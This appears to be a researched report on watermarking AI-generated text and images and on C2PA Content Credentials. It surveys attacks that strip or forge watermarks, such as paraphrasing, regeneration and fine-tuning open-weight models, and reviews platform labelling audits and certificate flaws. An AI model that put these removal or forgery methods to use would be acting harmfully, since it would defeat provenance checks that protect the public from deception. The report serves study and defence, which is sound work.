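A vendor can't prevent a watermark's removal by marking only text that is hard to change. If a prompt has just one good answer, the lack of alternatives that keeps an attacker from rewording it also keeps the vendor from hiding a mark in the choice of words.

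The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which resist only certain changes, such as a limited number of edits. Zhang and colleagues think these can still keep AI text out of training data and make cheating less convenient. Removal may also take a lot of work. Nobody knows how many attempts an essay would require, but if it needed 1,000 successful changes and half of all attempts preserved its quality, the attacker would have to make about 2,000 attempts.

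Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks. The average z-scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all low enough that more than 5% of unmarked texts would score higher. GPT-4 judged the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones.

### Objections to the assumptions

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found them doubtful. They first checked whether a text can still be traced to its original after many changes. In 4,555 tests, language models always identified which of two originals a text had come from, after up to 1,000 changes.

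The study then compared automated judges of quality with human ratings of 795 altered texts. The best judge scored 77%, where 100% is perfect. An attacker who relies on such judges will often accept changes that make the text worse. On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but only about 10% once human reviewers had excluded texts that had got worse.

An attacker may also be unable to get from some good answers to others through small changes. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a little at a time. Many of the versions in between would be poor stories, so an attacker who insisted on quality at every step would get stuck.

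The test of origins is less reassuring for vendors than it looks, because a story can lose its watermark while keeping its plot. The averages also hide a lot of variation. One type of attack on one watermark succeeded 49% of the time even after human review, although that figure is based on only 20 reviewed texts. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges could make the attacks practical, and language models have improved greatly since their tests.

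For program code, *Disappearing Ink* (2025) raises a different objection to the proof. No general method can decide whether a program does what the prompt asked, so the attacker can't always judge quality. This is a good objection, but it gives code watermarks little practical protection, because programmers routinely accept code that passes a few tests and an attacker could do the same. The paper also describes another way to break a common kind of code watermark.

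In any case, real attackers don't have to use the theorem's method, and other methods have worked much better.

### Everyday damage to images

People damage watermarks without meaning to when they compress, crop or resize a picture. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 photographs and 30 everyday edits to test the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks. With every edit at its harshest setting, it still found 99.72%, compared with 83% for the best other watermark tested. Google was testing its own product, but the lead is very large.

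*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) is a broader independent comparison of 32 other image watermarks. It tested them on 2,000 images with 34 kinds of alteration, from ordinary compression to deliberate attacks, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Many of the newer watermarks tolerated moderate compression, blurring, brightness changes and small crops.

Many watermarks that survived the other everyday edits failed when Abud and colleagues rotated the picture by 30 degrees. Most people rotate a photograph less than that to straighten the horizon, so the result probably overstates how often everyday editing removes watermarks by accident.

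Watermarks survived better in larger images. Across both everyday edits and attacks, detectors found an average of 59% of the marks in 299-by-299-pixel images and about 73% in 2040-by-1300-pixel images. A platform that shrinks uploads could therefore make their watermarks more vulnerable to later damage.

### Deliberate removal from images

In 2024 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held a competition to remove invisible watermarks from images while preserving their quality. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the fifth-place entry among 65 participants removed the watermarks from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. The winners of two tracks concluded in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) that determined attackers could remove very different kinds of watermark, even with little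 information about the watermarking system.

The fifth-placed entry defeated StegaStamp, which later ranked among the most robust watermarks in Abud's comparison of marks added to finished images. A watermark that performs well on average across many attacks can evidently still be defeated by one designed specifically against it.

Abud and colleagues found that the most damaging attacks used another AI model to redraw the picture. Watermarks added to a finished image mostly disappeared, while some of those built into the generation process survived much better. SynthID-Image belongs to the more vulnerable group, although Abud and colleagues didn't test it. Gowal and colleagues at Google write that perfect security is impossible, and that they aim to make important attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. Their 99.98% figure measures resistance to everyday edits, so it is weak evidence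 of resistance to a determined attacker.

Watermarks have improved since the competition. *SERUM* (2026) tests a newer design that adds the watermark during image generation. At a 1% false positive rate, detection stayed above 99% in four removal tests, but fell to about 91% and 89% in two heavier ones and to 58% in the harshest. Most tests used 10,000 images. The designers ran these tests themselves, and attackers have had little time to study the design.

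*Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) justifies *SERUM*'s caution about its competitors. In its tests, an attacker with a single marked image could defeat four existing watermarks, including Gaussian Shading, which had been among the best at surviving redrawing in Abud's tests. After the attack, the detector scored a marked image higher than an ordinary unmarked one less than 10% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Because attacked images usually scored lower than unmarked ones, someone who holds the key could notice the tampering.

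Removing a watermark can leave other traces in the image. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 750 attacked images. Only one lost its watermark, stayed faithful to the original and escaped a detector trained to recognise tampering. The paper recommends using such detectors for screening, not as proof that someone removed a mark.

### Deliberate removal from text

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, attacked six text watermarks and collected 26,096 outputs. One test used Google's SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark. The detector initially found the mark in 192 of 200 passages. Another language model then rewrote the passages, which removed the mark from 178 of those 192. Of these 178, 170 still passed an automated quality check. The rewriting model had neither the watermark key nor access to the detector.

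Removal rates alone can make an attack look better than it is. A different attack removed SynthID-Text from 186 of 191 passages, but only 49 met the quality standard. That standard is uncertain, since a related automated judge scored only 68% against human ratings in Harel-Canada's study. But ordinary rewriting would remain a serious threat even if the judge had overrated many of the 170 passages.

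A smaller test had a similar result. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed SynthID-Text from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. But the detector had recognised only 20% of the marked texts before paraphrasing, compared with 96% in Li's test. Both studies used the same open-source toolkit, so differences in settings or texts probably explain the gap. Neither study tested the versions that Google and Anthropic run.

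Other text watermarks also held up poorly against paraphrasing. In *VOW* (2026), no tested scheme remained reliably detectable after GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, paraphrased the text. The watermark in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) did better, with detection rates of 34.9% and 57.0% on two models after paraphrasing. The paraphrases preserved the meaning reasonably well, with a similarity score of 0.63, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt.

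A watermark can resist paraphrasing better if it depends on the meaning of the text instead of the exact words. *PASA* (2026) describes such a watermark, which survived better than word-based ones when a paraphrasing program changed both the vocabulary and the word order. This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem's attacker may also change the meaning.

A text watermark that is easy to remove can still catch people who don't try to remove it. Suppose 100 students hand in essays written by a model that watermarks its text, and 20 of them have another model rewrite the essay first. At the rates in Li's main test, the detector would find about 77 of the 80 unaltered essays and one or two of the 20 rewritten ones, which is more than three-quarters of the total.

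### Why an insider needs no attack

If the vendor in this example left the mark off half of its output, the teacher would catch about 39 students instead of 78. The vendor could do this by changing one setting, with no loss of quality, whereas a student who wanted to remove a mark would have to rewrite the essay and risk making it worse.

Zhang et al. and Harel-Canada et al. both leave this case out by assuming that the attacker's models are weaker than the vendor's.

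Access to the detector helps an attacker much less than access to the generator. Harel-Canada and colleagues recorded the lowest watermark score each text reached during an attack. An attacker would need live results from the detector to recognise that point, and stopping there would have raised the average success rate from 26% to 36%, before any check on quality. Someone with the key can also calculate how each word affects the score.

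Some business partners also have more access than outsiders do. Gowal and colleagues warn that attacks become much easier for anyone who has the same image with and without the watermark. A company that buys watermarking as a service has both copies, because it sends in the unmarked image and gets the marked one back. It could simply publish the unmarked copy, and the watermark's designer might never find out.

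### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model controls whether its output is marked. In the 2025 audit of image generators, many of the services that used open-weight models from two developers lacked those developers' marks. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training the watermark into the model's weights, so the model produces marked output without a separate marking step.

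So far these watermarks haven't been durable. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), most survived pruning, which removes less important parameters to make a model smaller. They varied in how well they resisted merging, which combines the parameters of two models. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, removed them.

Companies often fine-tune open-weight models for their own products, so many companies would remove the watermark by accident. A company that wanted to remove it could also fine-tune the model and say the loss was accidental.

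*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports some progress. Merging a marked model with a fine-tuned copy made the watermark easier to detect than in the fine-tuned copy alone, recovering some of what fine-tuning had destroyed. The new watermark didn't reduce the model's performance before merging, but it is less effective when a business fine-tunes the model and never merges it.

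Image generators can carry marks in their weights too. Stable Signature, for example, trains the mark into the part of the model that produces the final picture. Zhang and colleagues attacked it in 2023 experiments. On average, an unmarked image had about a 6 in a million chance of matching the mark as well as a marked image did before the attack, and about a 6 in 100 chance of matching it as well as a marked image did afterwards.

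A more durable watermark would constrain people who download a model, but not its developer, who decides whether to train the watermark in. People could also keep using older models that never had one.

A vendor that leaves its models' text unmarked also makes its competitors' watermarks easier to remove, because those models can be used to rewrite marked text. *WoE Wrote It?* paraphrased its texts with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. If every good rewriting model marked its own output, a rewrite would replace one company's mark with another's, and a shared detector could still recognise the text as AI-generated.

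### Forged watermarks

A forged watermark makes content look as if it came from a vendor that never produced it. Someone could put Google's mark on a genuine photograph of a crime, for instance, and use Google's detector to argue that the photograph was fake. The vendor would also get the blame for harmful content its model hadn't made.

Some watermarks can be forged with very little material. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking*, one leaked image was enough to make the detector accept forged marks almost every time. Li and colleagues tested forgery on Kirchenbauer's text watermark, using 100 texts in each of four settings. One method fooled the detector 98–100% of the time, though only 47–64% of the texts also met the quality standard. Another method succeeded at most 1% of the time.

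Designers can make forgery harder by tying the mark to the content, so that it doesn't fit if copied to another image. In *Beyond Detection* (2026), this reduced the share of correct bits in a forged mark from 99.7% to 49.6%, about what chance would give. SynthID-Image also ties its marks to the content. Gowal and colleagues suggest a second check, in which the vendor stores a fingerprint of each image it generates and accepts a mark only if the image matches a stored fingerprint. This would catch many forgeries, but outsiders would have to trust the vendor's records, and a vendor embarrassed by an image it did generate could claim that the mark was forged.

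Vendors have a legitimate reason to keep detectors closed, because a forger could use one to test altered versions of a picture. Sharing the key would be even riskier, a problem that public-key schemes try to avoid.

But closing the detector doesn't stop every forger. The successful method in Li's test relied on access to the marked model, including the scores it gave to possible next words. A vendor can withhold those scores and still let people use the detector. It can also limit how often each person uses the detector. An auditor looking for omissions needs to submit each item only once, while a forger who relies on the detector has to submit many versions of the same item.

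## Content Credentials on social platforms

Uploading a file to a social network normally removes its Content Credential, because the platform builds a new file without the signed record. An invisible watermark can survive this process. Platforms can read the record before discarding it and show viewers a label, but in a March 2026 test even the best platform labelled only two-thirds of the AI images and videos it received.

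### From the generator to the feed

Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to make a realistic picture of a flooded street and posts it on a social network. ChatGPT writes a Content Credential into the file, naming OpenAI as the signer and stating that AI generated the picture. The statement uses a standard term from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. Google's Gemini does the same. Meta AI uses the same term, but IPTC reports that Meta AI puts it in ordinary, unsigned photo metadata.

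A vendor can also leave the record out. In October 2025, the version of Sora that OpenAI offered to software developers added neither a Content Credential nor a visible mark.

The record survives if the user downloads the picture and uploads the same file. A screenshot is a new file, so it has no record. A platform that receives the record can check the signature and save the result in its database. It then makes smaller copies for phones and computers, and these usually lack the record. Viewers learn that AI made the picture only if the platform adds a label where they will see it. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* still lists displaying provenance information in the feed as a direction for research.

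The loss also affects every platform where the image is later posted. If someone saves the image of the flooded street from the first network and posts it on a second, the file no longer has Content Credentials, so the second network can't label it from metadata, no matter how well it handles them.

### Why re-encoding removes the record

A JPEG file contains a compressed picture and separate blocks of metadata, some of which hold the Content Credential, a signed record. To make a smaller copy, the platform's software unpacks the picture into a grid of pixels, shrinks the grid, compresses it again and writes a new file. The grid has no place for the credential, so the new file lacks it unless an engineer has set up the software to copy it across.

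Copying the record to the resized file isn't enough either, because the record includes a hash of the original file, which doesn't match the resized one. Anyone who checks the record gets an accurate warning that the file changed after signing, but the warning doesn't distinguish a routine resize from a forgery.

To publish a valid record, the platform has to check the original, write a new record of the resizing for each copy, link the new record to the old one, and sign it with the platform's own key. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) describes a small version of this process for websites that use the Drupal publishing system. One module reads the signature on an uploaded image and proposes a grade of AI involvement. The editor chooses a grade, which a second module records and turns into a visible label. A third module signs the published copies with the editor's declaration inside. Because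 the editor can override the proposed grade, a site could sign a declaration that understates the AI involvement shown in the original record.

A platform that doesn't want to sign every copy could keep the original record on its servers and let viewers open it from the label. It could also use a watermark to find a lost record, but Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026) describes this backup as partial and dependent on the platform. The backup also needs a working detector, and Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of the AI providers it examined had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other providers had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

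Europe's Code of Practice only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, but California's 2025 amendment obliges large platforms to make such information "conspicuously available".

### One Sora video on eight platforms

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with Sora and confirmed that its Content Credential included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They then posted the video with default settings on eight platforms owned by Google, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok and X.

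None of the eight platforms kept the record or gave viewers another way to read it. Only YouTube disclosed anything. It put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, which viewers had to click to open, and didn't mention AI.

TikTok had promised more than this. According to MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata*, the company said in 2024 that Content Credentials would stay on content after people downloaded it. Meta and Pinterest had promised only to label images, so they didn't break a promise in how they handled a video.

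Upload software tends to treat similar files alike, so one attempt per platform is reasonable evidence of what happened to Sora videos under the default settings that month. A single clip can't establish a failure rate, and it is weaker evidence about photographs or files from other generators. The test also couldn't show whether a platform had read the record without disclosing it. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

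### Indicator's two audits

In its first audit, published in October 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app generator but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve.

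Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives the results of a second audit, from March 2026, which used more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram did better than before. IPTC's analysis of the results shows which generators' files each platform recognised.

| Platform | Share labelled | Recognised | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | OpenAI, Google | Meta |
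| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI, Meta | Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI | Meta, and probably some of Google's |
| TikTok | About a third | Some from OpenAI or Google | Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's | Apparently OpenAI and Google |

Much of this pattern comes from mismatched formats. Instagram seems to look for the ordinary metadata that Meta AI writes and ignore C2PA records, while LinkedIn does the reverse. Pinterest reads both but couldn't interpret Google's C2PA records, which are more complex than OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that every generator write the information in both formats, which would have let LinkedIn recognise Meta's files and Instagram recognise everyone's.

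The audits and the Washington Post's test measure different things. A platform can read a record, label the post and still strip the record from the published file, so a good score from Indicator doesn't mean viewers can inspect the credential. A missing label is ambiguous, because the generator may have omitted the record, the upload may have destroyed it, or the platform may have ignored it. Indicator also found that the device used for the upload affected the result.

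Indicator chose the generators and posted the files itself, so the percentages also don't describe the AI content in an ordinary person's feed. People who want to deceive others can choose a generator that adds no marks or post a screenshot, so the platforms would probably label a smaller share of their content than of Indicator's.

### How widely people use Content Credentials

The coalition's own figures are much more favourable. C2PA said in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, published by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, gives the same number for the initiative's membership. Microsoft uses it for members and affiliates that support the standard. An organisation can join a group or support a standard without having a working product, so the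 claim about live applications needs better evidence than this number.

Membership in C2PA is a poor guide to what a company does in practice. Meta joined the steering committee in September 2024, but in the March 2026 audit it still didn't seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site.

TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026. C2PA (2026) announced that the company had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, creator education and labelling tools. The total doesn't show how many labels depended on Content Credentials or how much AI content TikTok missed. Three billion labels would cover 75% of 4 billion AI posts, but only 10% of 30 billion. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* also counts posts with an "AI info" label that users saw or clicked, but doesn't estimate how many AI posts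 had no label.

*C2PA content credentials* reports that IPTC's crawler had found Content Credentials on 15 of 6,845 published images (0.22%) by 1 July 2026, up from four images (0.09%) in May. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website, and the rest from seven news sites in countries including Kyrgyzstan, Chad and Japan. Thirteen records were valid. One had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image, which IPTC says usually happens because the network that delivers the file re-encodes it.

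The 0.22% figure doesn't measure how often records are stripped, because an image without a record may have lost it or never had one. None of the sites where the crawler found records is a social platform, so the figure is better evidence about news publishing than about social feeds.

Critics also doubt how much the records could prove even if everyone kept them. Rubin Lake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's review of the field, cites *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a critique from the research organisation RAND, as a warning against expecting too much security from these systems. A valid record doesn't show that the content is accurate. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which summarises a technical study of the C2PA specifications, advises against relying on the standard yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

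These warnings matter more for pictures presented as real photographs than for AI labels. A forger has an obvious reason to claim that a camera took a generated picture, but OpenAI has little reason to claim falsely that its model made a picture. A platform that reads "Issued by OpenAI" can therefore usually label the post as AI-generated with confidence.

### Cameras and phones

Leica and Nikon began adding support for Content Credentials to cameras in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. Google's Pixel 10 phone supports them too. But none of the 15 records that IPTC's crawler found had a camera maker's signature. OpenAI had signed six of them, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two.

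PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* blames a standoff. Camera makers told the site they were waiting for news publications to adopt the system, while publications were waiting for more cameras to support it. Both have less reason to go first because of how platforms treat signed pictures. A photographer can sign a picture with a Leica M11-P, but Fstoppers notes that most social platforms remove the record when the picture is uploaded. Participants at a June 2026 event described in Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* also found the standard hard for newsrooms to implement because it affects every step of making and publishing content.

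Samsung made a different choice with its Galaxy S25 phones, which add a record only when someone has edited a photo with AI. PetaPixel calls this backward. Someone who edits a protest photo with AI can remove the record, and the photo then looks just like an unedited Samsung photo, which has no record either. If the phone signed every photo, a missing record would at least be a reason for suspicion, except on platforms that also strip records from genuine photos.

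In September 2026, Apple introduced Apple Reference Image on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA-based systems attach their records after capture, so a compromised phone or editing program can change the picture first. In Apple's system, the camera sensor itself signs the pixels. Apple's servers provide one timestamp from before the photo and one from after it, which shows that the photo was taken between those times. Outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. Photographers have to turn the mode on, so an iPhone photo isn't suspicious just because it lacks this proof. Platforms would have to decide whether to support Apple's system alongside C2PA.

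### Do platforms gain from losing the record?

Google, Meta and TikTok run both feeds and AI generators, so labels could hurt them in two ways. Viewers might scroll past labelled posts, and creators might switch to a generator whose output doesn't get labelled. If AI posts account for 10% of viewing time, labels cut that time by 5%, and half of the lost time goes to other posts, total viewing falls by 0.25%. A platform with $100 billion a year in advertising revenue could then lose $250 million a year.

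Platforms may also strip records for a more innocent reason, which is to reduce file size. If a record is 20 kilobytes and the platform delivers a picture a million times, keeping the record adds 20 gigabytes of traffic. That is a good reason to leave the record out of the copies in the feed, but not to omit a label, which needs almost no data.

Privacy is a stronger objection. Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her production software supports C2PA and asked for her name and email address when she installed it, so a record in the file could expose her. Stripping the metadata would protect her, but a platform can remove personal details and still tell viewers that AI made a picture. The Sora record in the Washington Post's test identified OpenAI as the issuer,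 and a platform could disclose that without naming the user.

Mistaken labels can also make a platform cautious. After the complaints about retouched photographs, Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label, introduced in May 2024, with "AI info", which covers both generated and edited content, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. This could justify caution about edited pictures, but it doesn't explain missing labels on pictures made entirely by Meta AI.

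Old software causes some of the losses. Rubin Lake cites a June 2026 test by AI Identifiers in which only three of nine major platforms automatically accepted files with C2PA signatures. The others ran into file-transfer limits, moderation procedures and older publishing systems that strip metadata. However, old software didn't stop LinkedIn and Pinterest from making large improvements within five months. Both showed no label on the Washington Post's Sora video in October 2025 but labelled all of Indicator's OpenAI content by March 2026.

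How a platform labels its own AI output helps to separate these explanations. If technical difficulty is the cause, the platform should miss rivals' files more often than its own, because it can record that its own generator made a picture without reading any metadata. A company trying to protect its generator would label its own output less often. In the first audit, TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool, which fits the technical explanation. Instagram's results in the second audit also fit it.

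YouTube's results are harder to excuse. LinkedIn recognised everything except Meta's files, and Pinterest recognised everything except Google's. Both scored 67%, which suggests that Indicator took about a third of its files from each of Google, Meta and OpenAI. If the YouTube uploads had the same mix, OpenAI's files account for 33 points of YouTube's score of about 50, and Google's for the other 17. YouTube would then have labelled all of OpenAI's files but only about half of those from Google, its parent company.

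A self-interested company would produce that pattern, but poor coordination could too. The YouTube team may not have kept up with the Gemini team's changes, and Google's records were too complex for Pinterest to read. Still, LinkedIn could read them from outside the company. YouTube may also have received a different mix of files, since it mainly hosts video.

A better test would remove the differences in format. An auditor could give 100 Google images and 100 OpenAI images equivalent C2PA records, using test certificates that the platform had agreed to trust, and upload them all from the same device. If YouTube labelled 60 of Google's images and 80 of OpenAI's, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one in 500 trials, and file format couldn't explain it. The auditor could also upload identical files from places with and without a labelling law. If a platform labelled them only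 where the law required it, old software couldn't explain the difference.

Platforms could test whether they have a commercial motive to remove labels by hiding them from a random group of users and comparing that group's viewing time with that of users who see them, but outsiders can't run that experiment.

On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos will lose their place in recommendations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Instagram could lose some popular content as a result, so the change doesn't fit a simple story about protecting engagement. Previously, platforms relied largely on creators to disclose their use of AI, and often didn't flag AI videos promptly even when they could detect them, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). One unlabelled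 TikTok video, with what sounded like Donald Trump berating his cabinet, passed 3 million views within days.

Instagram still makes creators responsible for labelling AI content, even though it must detect unlabelled content to enforce that rule. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a more direct approach, in which X is testing automatic labels that show how a post used AI and why X flagged it, so that creators can challenge mistakes. Automatic detection could catch content that never had a Content Credential, but it can also flag authentic photographs. Repeating Indicator's March uploads without creator labels would show how much AI content Instagram now catches by itself.

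## False and revoked Content Credentials

A Content Credential that survives an upload can still be false. In September 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon camera would sign an AI-generated picture as if the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the certificates used for such signatures, but in 2026 one of Adobe's checking tools still reported that picture's signature as valid. An AI vendor can sign a false record without a flaw like Nikon's, because it writes its own records and holds the signing key.

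### From the shutter to the signature

*Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, uses a camera as its example. The camera's statements about a picture, which C2PA calls assertions, can include the camera's details, a small preview and the picture's hash. The camera's software lists the assertions in a document called the claim and signs it.

The claim identifies each assertion by its hash. If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If they rewrite the assertion to fit, it no longer matches the claim, and if they rewrite the claim, the signature is no longer valid. With a 256-bit hash, the probability that an altered picture would match by chance is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

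A signature shows only that somebody's key produced it, so a certificate is needed to identify whose key it is. A certification authority issues and signs the certificate, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. A validator, the program that checks the record, traces the signature to its certificate, and the certificate to an authority on the list. Anyone can make their own certificate, but the validator will report its issuer as unrecognised.

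Certificates expire, and an authority can revoke one early, for example if someone steals the key, so a validator needs to know when a file was signed. The signing software can get proof of the time by sending a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the time. The Content Authenticity Initiative compares this authority to a notary. If a certificate expires in June 2026 and somebody checks a picture in 2030, a timestamp from May 2026 shows that the picture was signed before the certificate expired. Without a timestamp, the validator can't rule out that someone signed it with the old key after that date.

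Passing all these checks shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the parts it covers, but not that the assertions were true. This limit is intentional. Under its guiding principles, C2PA should judge only whether provenance data is well formed, belongs to the file and is free from tampering, not whether it is "good" or "bad".

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon introduced signing on 27 August 2025 in a firmware update for its Z6III camera. It aimed the new Authenticity Service mainly at media organisations and creators whose work must be highly trustworthy. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that photographer Adam Horshack had made the Z6III sign a picture from another camera that had no signing feature.

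The fault was in a mode that overlays a new exposure on a picture already stored on the memory card. The camera didn't check where the stored picture had come from, and it signed the combined image as a photo it had taken. The Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted the image, though Horshack hadn't stolen a key or broken any cryptography.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and had suspended the service by the next day, according to the notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Over the next two weeks, Horshack also got the camera to sign an entirely AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the email that Nikon then sent to registered users. In it, Nikon said that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued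 since the launch and that the credentials on users' pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance, which left photographers without that proof even for genuine pictures.

The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing certificates to new users, but a camera that already had one could continue to sign. Nikon's cloud service deleted the certificate when the owner next synchronised the camera, so a forger could keep it by not synchronising. A bigger problem was that the standard validation software didn't check by default whether an authority had revoked a certificate. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures correctly failed. He asked the developers of one open-source validator to make the check automatic.

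Sources differ on the date of the revocation. PetaPixel reported on 22 September 2025 that Nikon had already revoked the signatures, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* dates the revocation of Horshack's certificate to November. That paper is dated 23 April 2026 and describes a test "over six months later", which fits September better than November.

The service was still off a year later, on 25 August 2026, when Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) described it as disabled. Nikon released another update for the camera on 14 October. The changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) cover lenses, exposure and autofocus but do not include a repair to the signing feature.

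Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. Nikon also had little chance of keeping the flaw quiet, because the demonstration was public and anyone who owned the camera could repeat it. If a Nikon engineer had found the flaw first, the company could have fixed it in a routine update without revoking anything, and outsiders would have had no reason to doubt the pictures its cameras had already signed.

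### The 2026 analysis of the specifications

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. Researchers from the US National Security Agency, the company Hacker Factor and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, described the exchange of messages mathematically and searched for ways an attacker could leave the participants with different beliefs. They also tested validators that people use. They found the underlying cryptography sound but concluded that C2PA had combined its parts badly.

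The timestamp in a Content Credential protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it and the record will still validate. Researchers did this to an image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's validator displayed the altered date without a warning.

An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so replacing a timestamp should make a picture look newer, not older. Someone could use this to present a picture of last year's flood as this morning's. A replacement could also discredit a genuine photograph if the new timestamp falls after the signing certificate expired. Making a picture look older would require an authority willing to give a false time. C2PA's plan for its trust lists lets companies that make signing products obtain timestamp certificates too. A company with both kinds of certificate could choose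 both the contents of a credential and its date.

**Revoked certificates.** C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. Validators may check a certificate only by asking an online service about it, which can reveal whose pictures someone is viewing. The researchers would rather have validators download the complete list of revoked certificates, so that they could check a certificate without revealing which one, but C2PA forbids this.

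Two validators that C2PA recognises as conforming gave different results for Horshack's AI picture. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation, so Verifieddit may have given the right answer for some other reason.

The Content Authenticity Initiative argues that a validator doesn't have to check for revocation when somebody views a picture if a timestamp proves that the software signed it while the certificate was good. This works if a thief steals a key in March, because pictures signed in January are still trustworthy, but not for Nikon, whose cameras would have signed false pictures from the day the service began. To reject those, the authority would have to date the revocation back to the launch, and validators would have to look it up.

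**Unprotected and expired records.** C2PA lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash so that someone can later delete private details such as a location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the GPS position. The researchers changed the position in a picture from that phone, and another conforming validator displayed the false position. They also checked an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State. It validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

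The researchers write that version 2.3 of the C2PA specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They had blamed some of the contradictory results on records that didn't state which version of the specification they followed. Version 2.3 lets signing software include this information but doesn't require it. It also lets another of C2PA's hashing methods exclude parts of a file, although the researchers want the signature to protect the entire file.

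### Signing in a data centre or on a device

Signing is hard to secure on a device the user owns. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, explains that the owner of a PC can usually replace or alter any program on it, including the one that writes the claim. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but does little to stop another program from using it. Phones are safer, because Android and iOS can detect tampering and confirm that the expected signing program is running.

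Some expensive cameras have protected chips, but Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't give high-confidence results. They expect signing on devices to leave some AI pictures with no record and to give some real photographs a record that wrongly marks them as synthetic.

Even signing software that works as intended can certify only the data it receives. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) points out that the connection between a camera's sensor and its processor usually has no encryption or authentication, so an attacker can insert a fabricated picture there. The paper proposes that the sensor authenticate itself to the processor, which would then sign the picture in an isolated area. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a check that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a screen. This check addresses a different trick from Horshack's,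 since his AI picture entered the camera as a file.

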